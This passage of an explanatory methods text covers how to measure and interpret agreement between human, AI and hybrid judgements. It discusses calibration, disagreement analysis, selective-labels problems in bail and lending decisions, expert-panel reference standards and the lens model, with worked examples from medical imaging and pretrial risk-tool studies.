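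ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in a group and *N* the total. A low value is no guarantee of useful forecasts. An arm that gave every scan in the example a 20% chance of disease would have perfect calibration, since 200 of the 1,000 patients have it, but it could not tell anyone apart. A similar caution applies to *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which compared the overall spread of grades that models and human raters gave to French essays. The models' spread was closer to the reference grades, with errors of 0.08 to 0.15 against 0.19 for the raters. Its own discussion warns against calling this superhuman performance.

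A difference plot, also known as a Bland–Altman plot, compares the arms directly and needs no reference standard. For each case, the researcher calculates the difference between the AI's figure and the human's, and plots it against the average of the two. If the differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, about 95% of them should lie within the limits of agreement:

*d̄* ± 1.96*s*.

*Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used this method to compare software with the average reading of three experts, who estimated children's skeletal maturity from X-rays. The method also works for probabilities. If the AI's probabilities in the 1,000-scan example are 3 points lower than the human's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the limits run from −42 to +36 points. The AI and the human can therefore be far apart on a particular patient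 even though their averages are almost the same.

The plot can reveal a difference in confidence. If the AI's probabilities are higher than the human's when both are high and lower when both are low, the AI is expressing more certainty, even if the two always reach the same conclusion. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first can help, because the limits of 0 and 1 compress differences at both ends of the scale. The plot does not show whose confidence is better justified. That requires a calibration check against known outcomes.

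### Where the disagreements are

A single figure for agreement can hide where the disagreements are concentrated. The simplest way to find out is to group the cases and measure disagreement in each group. Suppose that among 200 scans with disease, only the human is right on 30 and only the AI is right on 40. Among 800 healthy scans, only the human is right on 60 and only the AI is right on 100. The two then disagree on 35% of the scans with disease and 20% of the healthy ones.

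*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, broke down disagreements by the reader's experience and by who was right.

| Reader | Discordant readings | AI right, reader missed a cancer | AI right, reader raised a false alarm | Reader right, AI missed a cancer | Reader right, AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 49% | 5% | 21% | 25% |
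| Senior residents | 380 | 57% | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Junior residents | 838 | 60% | 7% | 12% | 22% |

The three groups agreed with the AI at similar rates, between 81% and 84%. But the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents and 55% of its disagreements with consultants. If everyone had to follow the AI, consultants would therefore lose more correct judgements than junior residents would. In every group, the most common disagreement was over a cancer that the reader had missed. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the disagreements.

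Analysts can also sort cases by how much people disagree about them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights each error by how lopsided the human vote was, using |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|. An error on a case that people decided 10–0 counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 split. For one model that identifies toxic comments, the ordinary error rate was 5.3% and the weighted rate was 1.8%, so most of its errors were on comments that people also disputed. In the French essay study, human raters gave exactly the same grade 78% of the time on essays where all four models were correct, and 63% of the time where all four were wrong.

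Disagreement between the AI and people is more worrying when people agree with one another. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), people labelling Icelandic blog comments agreed closely on which ones expressed sympathy, scoring 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The AI's kappa with their combined labels was only 0.24. Ambiguous comments cannot explain the gap, since people had little trouble agreeing on them.

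### Predicting which cases will split readers

Researchers can also train a model to predict disagreement before anyone reads the case. An early example is *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018), which used photographs of the retina that doctors grade from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist. The researchers aimed to identify such patients automatically and get them a second opinion.

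If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of doctors choosing each grade, the chance that two grades drawn at random from those shares will differ is

*U* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅²).

*U* is 0 when all the doctors agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two grades. The usual approach was to train a model to predict the grades and then calculate *U* from its predictions. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict disagreement directly, and proved that this avoids a bias in the usual approach.

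The bias arises because doctors may have information that the model lacks. For example, two patients may have identical photographs but medical histories that make it clear that one has grade 1 and the other grade 3. Doctors who know the histories agree completely, so *U* is 0 for both patients. A model that has only the photograph predicts a 50% chance of each grade, so the calculation gives 0.5. A model trained on the disagreement itself would learn to predict a *U* of 0 for photographs like these.

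In practice the gain was small. The direct method distinguished high-disagreement images from low-disagreement ones with an area under the ROC curve of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the usual method.

A prediction score can help decide which cases go to a second reader, but a simple rule may be more useful for explaining what the difficult cases have in common. The researcher marks each of the 1,000 scans as discordant or not, then fits a decision tree limited to two or three facts, such as the scanner type and the patient's age. The resulting rule might be "portable scanner and patient over 80". A good rule picks out a group where disagreement is common and covers a decent share of the 230 discordant cases. To improve a hybrid, the researcher should also fit separate rules to the 90 cases where only the human was right and the 140 where only the AI was. Separating these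 cases requires known outcomes, which are often missing.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Anyone who splits the data in enough ways will find a group with unusually high disagreement. Suppose the 1,000 scans come from 20 hospitals, 50 from each, and the true rate of disagreement is 23% everywhere. The observed rates will still vary, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest of the 20 will typically be around 34%. If the researcher tests each hospital separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Decision trees make this problem worse because the software may try thousands of splits and keep the most striking one.

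The remedy is to set some cases aside before looking for patterns. The researcher might search for rules in 600 scans and keep 400 for a single test at the end. Suppose the portable-scanner rule matches 72 of the 600 scans, and 40 of those (56%) are discordant. It also matches 48 of the held-out scans, and 19 of those (40%) are discordant. The pattern seems real, since 40% is well above 23%, but it is weaker than it first appeared. The figure to report is 40%, with an interval of roughly 26% to 53%. If the researcher then adjusts the rule to fit the held-out scans better, testing it again will require new scans.

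All the images from one patient should go on the same side of the split, as Raghu and colleagues ensured. Otherwise a model can do well by recognising patients from its training data. The junior residents' 838 discordant mammogram readings came from only 220 patients, so a few difficult patients could account for much of an apparent pattern. Thresholds, like rules, should be tested on cases that weren't used to choose them. Berger and colleagues first chose the machine's cut-off for a positive answer on the same cases they scored, then confirmed that their results held when they chose it on separate cases.

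### Why the human baseline matters

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement among people, among AI systems and between the two. The study collected 103,592 interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. It calculated how often these readers disagreed about whether each finding was present, and did the same for the AI models GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5.

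Overall, the three rates were almost the same. People disagreed with one another 31.8% of the time, AI systems with people 32.3%, and AI systems with one another 33.8%. These figures match the simple averages of the rates for the nine findings below, which vary much more.

| Finding | Human–human | AI–human | AI–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
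| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Lung opacity | 32.5% | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 35.1% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 29.1% | 27.9% | 37.4% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 32.7% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |

The 20% disagreement between AI and people over pneumonia is less worrying than the AI–human column alone suggests, because people disagreed with one another even more. On these figures, the AI differed from people no more than a colleague would. The 44% disagreement over whether an X-ray was normal deserves more attention, because people disagreed with one another only 26% of the time. The AI systems mostly agreed with one another on that question, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

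The human–human rates come from 300 CheXthought images and the AI rates from 604 X-rays in two other collections, so differences between the images could account for some of the gaps in the table. The radiologists could also open the original hospital report after about two minutes, and the median interpretation took 5.3 minutes, so some of their agreement may come from having read the same report.

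The disagreement rates are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. Across 22,712 X-rays with more than one reader, Sharma and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several readers) of 0.92 for pneumothorax, the highest of any finding. On a yes-or-no question, two readers with a kappa that high can disagree on at most about 4% of images. Yet pneumothorax has the highest human–human disagreement in the table, at 37.6%. The 300 images may have been unusual, or the rates may count only images on which somebody reported the finding. Until that is clear, the table is better evidence that disagreement varies by finding than of how much disagreement there is.

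Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict both kinds of disagreement from the image. Its average predictions were close, at 36.0% for human–human disagreement and 35.1% for AI–human. Across the nine findings, however, the correlation between predicted and observed rates works out at about 0.9 for AI–human disagreement but about −0.3 for human–human. The model predicted the most human disagreement for normal X-rays, where people disagreed least.

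Other fields need a human baseline too. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, people and AI models judged whether research questions had been answered. Kappa was only 0.17 between the human readers, but 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. A low kappa between a model and a person would mean little here, because the people also disagreed with each other. The study proposes measuring human agreement first and redesigning the labels if agreement is too low.

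One way to include the baseline is to compare the AI–human kappa directly with the human–human kappa. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, a study of rectal cancer scans, found kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between its AI and two senior radiologists. This agreement did not differ significantly from that between senior and mid-level radiologists (*p* = .07), but a nonsignificant difference does not establish equivalence. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the AI or that annotator better matches the others. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether agreement across all the annotations stays close to the human level when an AI replaces a person.

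The results of all these methods depend on who the humans are. *The Alternative Annotator Test* warns that a researcher could make an AI look good by comparing it with careless or untrained people, and asks researchers always to report how well the humans agreed. The standard can also vary with the readers' experience. In CheXthought, kappa was 0.68 among the most junior trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists. An AI with a kappa of 0.73 against human readers would meet the trainees' standard but not the radiologists'.

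## Judging who is right when outcomes are missing

Researchers can count disagreements without knowing the truth, but they need outcomes to judge whether the human, AI or hybrid analysis was right. In many fields, an earlier decision determines which outcomes they can observe. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the known outcomes (the labels) come from a selected group of cases.

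In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. When the AI would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, it was easy to check who was right because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. But the company had no repayment record for loans that the officers refused and the AI would have made.

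Ignoring missing outcomes can make an algorithm look worse than it is. Suppose a risk tool recommends detaining 100 defendants. The judge detains 60 and releases 40, often for reasons missing from the file, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court. Eight of the 40 fail to return, so the tool was wrong in 80% of the cases with known outcomes. But if 30 of the 60 detained defendants would also have failed to return, the tool was wrong in 62% of all 100 cases.

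Filling in the missing outcomes carelessly can have the opposite effect. An analyst might assume that the 60 defendants in jail would have failed to return at the same 20% rate as those who were released, when their true rate is 50%. An algorithm that would release those 60 then looks much safer than it is.

*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) used data from Kentucky to examine the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that many American courts use. It argued that always recommending release would easily beat the PSA, with 85% accuracy against 64%. But the Kentucky data covered only released defendants, as the paper concedes. Releasing everyone would also release the people whom judges had detained, and they may have been riskier. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because the 64% measures how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. Always recommending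 release would get 50% on that measure.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the fact that courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend or miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. A researcher has an algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, then removes the riskiest 100 as if the judge had detained them. If 50 of those 100 offended or missed court, 130 failures remain among the 800 still released. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with 20 fewer failures. The researcher knows every outcome in this calculation because the lenient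 judge released everyone the algorithm ranked.

This method tests the algorithm as an addition to a lenient judge, not as a replacement, and it can't show what would happen if courts released more people than the most lenient judge does. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come instead from a policy simulation, in which their algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. An algorithm that detains different people at the same overall rate must release some whom the judges detained, so these figures depend partly on estimates of outcomes that nobody observed.

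Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two of these, and found that violent crime also fell and that the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. In a later study, Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. According to *Man and machine*, he still estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

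### Randomising the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge in each case saw the PSA's recommendation. This created a human-alone arm and a hybrid arm, while a person still made every decision, as the law may require. The AI-alone arm is hypothetical, because the researchers can calculate the tool's recommendation in every case but nobody acts on it alone.

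The judge in these hearings chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, and cash bail. The researchers score every arm against what the person would do if released on a signature bond. An arm makes an error if it releases someone who goes on to offend, or if it sets cash bail for someone who would not have offended.

Take all the arrestees in one group of the trial, and let

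- *s* be the share whom the judge releases and who do not offend,
- *m* be the share whom the judge releases and who do offend,
- *u* be the share who get cash bail unnecessarily.

The researchers can observe *s* and *m* but not *u*. If one unnecessary bail decision is ℓ times as bad as one missed offender, the group's error score is

*E* = *m* + ℓ*u*.

When ℓ is 1, this is the ordinary error rate.

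Everyone who would not offend if released either gets released or gets bail unnecessarily, so *s* + *u* is the share of arrestees who would not offend. Because the researchers assigned cases at random, that share is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. Writing 0 for the group without advice and 1 for the group with it,

*s*₀ + *u*₀ = *s*₁ + *u*₁, and so *u*₁ − *u*₀ = *s*₀ − *s*₁.

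The difference in error is therefore

*E*₁ − *E*₀ = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + ℓ(*s*₀ − *s*₁),

and the researchers know everything on the right. (The published article has the wrong sign in one line of this step, but its theorem is correct.)

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it, and releases 750 people in each group. Without advice, 600 of those released don't offend and 150 do. With advice, 610 don't and 140 do. The advice has prevented 10 releases of people who would have offended and 10 unnecessary cash bail decisions, so the error rate is 2 percentage points lower. But the error rate itself is still almost unknown. Without advice, it could be anywhere from 16% to 40%, depending on how many of the 250 people given cash bail would have offended if released.

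D'Amour shows that the same result needs only two figures that many organisations already track. If *r* is the share of people released,

*E*₁ − *E*₀ = (1 + ℓ)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) − ℓ(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

The formula adds an explicit weight for each kind of error, which matters most when the errors harm different people. In lending, a default costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant, and that harm never appears in the lender's records.

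### What the tool would have done alone

The cancellation does not work for the AI-alone arm, because no group of arrestees received the tool's decisions. Researchers can still narrow down the answer by sorting cases by what the judge did and what the tool recommended. The table gives the counts from a 2024 draft of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues.

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Without advice | With advice | Outcome after release |
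|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 | Known |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 | Unknown |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 | Known |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 | Unknown |
| Total | | 943 | 948 | |

When the judge and the tool agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy, even if both favour cash bail and the outcome is unknown. When the judge released someone against the tool's recommendation, the outcome shows who was right. Only the cases where the judge set bail and the tool would have released the person remain uncertain.

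Let *x* be the share of all cases in which the judge released someone against the tool's recommendation and the person offended, and *y* the share in which the person did not. Let *g* be the share in which the judge set bail and the tool favoured release, and *w* the unknown part of *g* who would have offended. Then

*E*(tool) − *E*(judge) = (ℓ*y* − *x*) + *w* − ℓ(*g* − *w*) = ℓ(*y* − *g*) − *x* + (1 + ℓ)*w*.

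Since *w* must lie between 0 and *g*, the answer must lie within a range of width (1 + ℓ)*g*.

The counts without advice show how this works. The paper does not break down the 195 released people by outcome. If 49 of them offended, which is about the 25% rate in the whole sample, the judge was wrong about those 49 and the tool was wrong about the other 146, a difference of 97. On the 89 uncertain cases, the tool could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge to 89 more. Overall, the tool would then have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge in 943 cases, giving it an error rate 1 to 20 percentage points higher.

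The other half of the trial narrows the range, because the people whom the tool would release should be similar in both groups. If people whom the tool would release and who offended after release make up 12% of cases in one group and 10% in the other, then at least 12% of all arrestees must be people whom the tool would release and who would offend if released. The same reasoning sets a minimum for those who would not offend. With advice, the judge set bail for only 70 of the 948 people when the tool favoured release, so at ℓ = 1 the range shrinks from about 19 points to 15 or less.

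An exact answer requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming, among other things, that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded data. This assumption rules out the possibility that the judge acted on something outside the file, which is often the main reason to distrust the recorded data.

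### What happened in Dane County

The PSA is closer to Burgess's 1928 tally than to a chatbot. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

The judge and the tool agreed on 69.9% of cases without advice and 75.5% with it. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was about 0.30 without advice and 0.43 with it. The tool's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in about 70% of the disagreements in each group. The judge set cash bail in 25% of cases without advice and 26% with it, so the advice affected which defendants got cash bail more than it affected the share who did.

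This extra agreement did not make the judge more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the error rate, missed offenders or unnecessary bail, either overall or for any group by race or sex. The best rule they found for when to show the judge the tool's advice was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, which would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

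The tool alone would have set unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge, while the differences in missed offenders were generally not significant. Which arm is better therefore depends on ℓ, how bad one unnecessary bail decision is relative to one missed offender. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was significantly better only if ℓ was at least 1.78. When the two errors were weighted equally (ℓ = 1), the overall comparison was inconclusive, which is weaker than the article's statement that the tool's decisions were "less accurate". But the evidence did not favour the tool at any ℓ from 0.01 to 100. The evidence against the tool was stronger for non-white arrestees, for whom its error rate was significantly higher even at ℓ = 1. It was also stronger for violent crime, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found in the 2024 draft that the judge did better once ℓ reached 0.35,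 so even if a missed offender is nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision.

The same method can assess an AI that was never part of the trial, as long as researchers can run that AI on the old cases. Researchers gave the language model Llama 3 the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have set unnecessary bail much more often than the judge. This is weak evidence about what current models could do, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and the prompt did not include how often arrestees in the county offend.

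Both results also depend on a cut-off. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, so some of its extra errors may come from how the county set up the formula rather than from ranking defendants' risk poorly. A more lenient cut-off could narrow the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which may be one reason their results favour the algorithm more.

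The published article uses interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which randomised hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years. The advice had a modest effect on decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all arrestees with the tool and 27% without it had new criminal activity, and there was no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The summary does not evaluate the tool alone, so the three-way comparison still relies on the interim data.

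Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of them certain. One is that the tool was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. But this evidence has its own selective labels problem, because it covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and the high scorers who got out may have been safer than those who stayed in jail.

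The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. This also matters for the scoring method, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would pay cash bail, go home and offend anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and say that accounting for both would require stronger assumptions.

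The method also assumes that the advice can affect what arrestees do only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This may not have held in the trial. Defence lawyers also saw the tool's output, so some arrestees may have heard about it. The tool also recommended a level of supervision. If that advice led to closer supervision of some people on signature bonds, they may have behaved differently from similar people in the other group, and the cancellation would no longer be exact.

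### Expert panels and contested diagnoses

The bail problem also occurs in medicine. If doctors expect that a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest won't recover, and they withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained on such records may learn to make the same pessimistic predictions and appear accurate because those patients died.

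Randomising advice would not fully solve this, because the outcome would still be missing for every patient whose treatment doctors withdrew. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles the missing outcomes by splitting the patients into two groups. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened as imperfect evidence. Keeping the two sets of results separate lets readers see how much of a model's apparent success depends on guesses.

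Expert panels are a common reference standard even when a better one is possible, because biopsies and long follow-ups are expensive. Random errors by the panel make every arm look less accurate than it is and shrink the measured differences between arms. If the panel's errors resemble those of one arm, they can reverse the ranking.

Suppose a panel labels 1,000 scans as showing a disease or not, and gets 100 wrong. An AI system is wrong on 50, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's. A radiologist with the same training as the panel is wrong on 150, including all 100 of the panel's mistakes. The radiologist matches the panel on 950 scans and the AI on only about 860, so the radiologist appears about 9 percentage points more accurate, even though the AI is actually 10 points more accurate. An AI trained on labels from similar experts could gain the same unfair advantage over a doctor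 who doesn't share those experts' mistakes.

The usual precaution, keeping panel members out of the human-alone arm, does not prevent this, because colleagues can share a mistaken belief without discussing a case. Getting biopsy or follow-up results for a random sample of scans helps more, as does oversampling the scans on which the arms disagree. In the example, the AI and the radiologist disagree on roughly 185 scans, so checking even 60 of those would probably show which of the two the panel was favouring.

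Some diagnoses cannot be confirmed by a test such as a biopsy. Psychiatrists, for example, may disagree about a patient because they draw the boundary of a disorder in different places, and more data about the patient will not settle where it belongs. If researchers treat the majority opinion as correct, a 6–5 split means that five experts are scored as wrong, along with any AI that agreed with them. Researchers can instead report how often each arm's answer falls within the range of expert opinion, or score the arms under each definition separately. If the ranking changes with the definition, the arms disagree about the definition, and the study has not shown that one of them reads the evidence better.

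### Answers that arrive late or never

Forecasts and intelligence judgements often concern events years away. A researcher who wants results sooner can score the questions that have already resolved, but these are a biased sample. A question such as "Will this country test a missile before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but as no only once the deadline passes. Almost all the early answers to such questions will therefore be yes, and whichever arm gives higher probabilities will score better than it should. It is safer to score only questions whose deadline has passed.

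Warnings can also change the outcome. If a government reinforces its border after an analyst warns of an attack, and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have prevented the attack. An AI that gave the attack a low probability would get a better Brier score than the analyst either way. Here too, acting on one arm's judgement means that the outcome needed to test it is never observed.

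Even a known outcome is a weak guide to whether a particular decision was sound. A judge who releases someone with a 5% risk of offending has not necessarily made a mistake if that person offends. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An expert answer key avoids the effect of luck but, according to the paper, is often impractical to produce. Averaging over many cases also reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't help with a question that comes up once, such as whether a particular government intends to invade.

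Some questions never resolve. Nobody will find out whether a war would have started without sanctions, and a government's intentions may never become known. Researchers can instead test human, AI and hybrid analyses on past cases whose answers later came out, using only the reports that analysts had at the time. This is a fair test for people who do not recognise the case, but the outcome may be in a language model's training data.

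## Tracing why people and AI differ

Suppose an emergency doctor sends a man with mild chest pain home, while software that reads the same record flags him for a heart test. The hospital's best response depends on why the two differed, and later events won't show that, though they may show who was right. If the doctor saw something reassuring that nobody wrote down, the hospital should let the decision stand or start recording what the doctor saw. Recording more won't help if the doctor was tired and would have ordered the test on another day.

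At least six kinds of cause can produce this disagreement.

| Cause | How it could arise here | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The doctor saw the man walk in comfortably, which the record omits | Give both arms the same evidence and rerun them |
| Different weights | Both know his age, but the doctor finds it more reassuring | Change one fact at a time, or estimate each arm's weights from many cases |
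| Random inconsistency | The doctor would have ordered the test on another day | Give each arm the same case again, disguised |
| Different thresholds or goals | Both put the risk at 3%, but the doctor tests above 5% and the software above 2% | Collect probabilities and apply one cut-off to both |
| Training labels that measure something else | The software learned to predict a blood result, not a heart attack | Rescore or retrain against a better measure |
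| Plain mistakes | The doctor misread a lab value | Check each claim against the record, correct errors and rerun |

Having people judge the same cases twice takes little effort and is worth doing early, because it shows how much disagreement is left for other causes to explain. Suppose a doctor departs at random from their own usual answer on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If they see every case twice, they will contradict themselves on 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). They will also disagree on 10% of cases with a machine that always gives their usual answer, and all of that disagreement will come from the doctor's inconsistency.

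Thresholds can create much larger gaps. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for the severity of a bleed in the gut. The doctors admitted 86% of patients. Admitting everyone who scored above 0 would have meant admitting 88%, while admitting only those who scored above 7 would have meant admitting 40%. The second rule must disagree with the doctors on at least 46% of patients, even though both rules use the same score.

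The stricter rule was much more accurate than the doctors, at 79% against 55%. But it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them. The doctors seem to have been trying to avoid missing anyone, but accuracy gives missed patients no more weight than other errors.

Training labels are harder to check, because the problem may lie in data that everyone takes for granted. A heart attack involves a blocked artery, but an algorithm has to predict something in the records, such as a troponin blood test or a pattern on an electrocardiogram. Obermeyer (2023) made this point in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk to anaesthesia researchers, and suggested first working out what data one would collect with an unlimited budget. Vague labels cause problems for people too. In CheXthought, a large study of chest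 X-ray readings, Sharma and colleagues found a kappa of 0.70 for fractures but only 0.23 for a catch-all category of pleural abnormalities. Because both are rare, they attribute the difference to how the category is defined.

People usually find mistakes by comparing the answer with the record. With a language model, the researcher should also challenge some correct answers as a control, since the model may change an answer just because someone questioned it.

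### The lens model

Different weights and inconsistency are hard to tell apart in a single case, but easier over many. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception, was designed for this. Researchers usually use it to compare a person's judgements with the truth. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a version that compares two people, and a machine can take the place of one of them.

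Suppose a doctor and a machine each score the same 200 patients' risk from 0 to 100. For each of them, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the scores from the recorded facts, known as cues. This divides every score into a part that the regression predicts and a remainder. The correlation between the doctor's scores and the machine's is then

*r* = *G* · *R*₁ · *R*₂ + *C* · √(1 − *R*₁²) · √(1 − *R*₂²),

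where

- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the correlations between each one's actual scores and the scores their regression predicts, a measure of how consistently they apply a linear rule,
- *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predicted scores, a measure of how similar the two rules are,
- *C* is the correlation between the two sets of remainders.

The formula follows from how regression works. If both sets of scores have a variance of 1, the predicted parts have variances of *R*₁² and *R*₂², and the remainders have variances of 1 − *R*₁² and 1 − *R*₂². Each remainder is uncorrelated with every cue, so it is uncorrelated with the other arm's predicted scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores is therefore the covariance of the predicted parts plus the covariance of the remainders, which are the two terms in the formula.

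Suppose *G* is 0.9, the doctor's consistency is 0.75, and the machine is a simple formula with a consistency of 1. The second term is zero because the machine has no remainder, so *r* is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.675. If the doctor applied the same rule with perfect consistency, the correlation would rise to 0.9. If the doctor adopted the machine's weights but stayed just as inconsistent, it would rise only to 0.75. A hospital that wanted the two to agree would therefore gain more by making the doctor more consistent than by changing the doctor's weights.

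These values are realistic. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in which people's judgements could be compared with the truth. On average, *G* was 0.81, people's consistency was 0.80, and their judgements correlated at 0.55 with the truth. Replacing each person with the regression model of their own judgements would have raised this correlation to about 0.64, because the model applies the person's rule consistently.

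Inconsistency can also make people who share a policy appear to disagree. In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 insurance managers rated job applicants, and their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If the managers at the two extremes had used the same rule, their ratings would still have correlated at only about 0.32, ignoring the second term. The average of all the managers' ratings had a consistency of 0.74, higher than any individual's. Language models are often more consistent than people at labelling data, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Their answers still vary from run to run, so researchers should estimate the machine's consistency rather than assume it is 1.

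But a low *R* does not prove that someone is inconsistent. A doctor might worry about fever only in patients who have recently had surgery. A regression that gives fever a single weight cannot capture this rule, so *R* will fall even if the doctor always follows it. *R* will also fall if the doctor uses evidence that is not among the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests that those people were using information the researchers had not measured. If the doctor scores the same cases again and the scores barely change, most of what the regression leaves unexplained isn't random, and replacing the doctor with the regression would discard it.

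Correlation is also unaffected by constant differences. If the machine scores every patient 20 points higher than the doctor does, *r* can still be 1, although the two will make different decisions at any shared cut-off.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. It estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights and ten models each gave to 45 features of 1,000 fair-trial cases. It then compared each model's weights with the court's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Telling the models which features the court weighted heavily raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. The facts of the cases stayed the same, so the weight these two models originally gave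 the features must have been part of the reason they differed from the court.

Cosine similarity is stricter than *G*. If age and years in work rise together, a person who relies on one and a machine that relies on the other will make similar predictions, so *G* will be high even though their weights are quite different.

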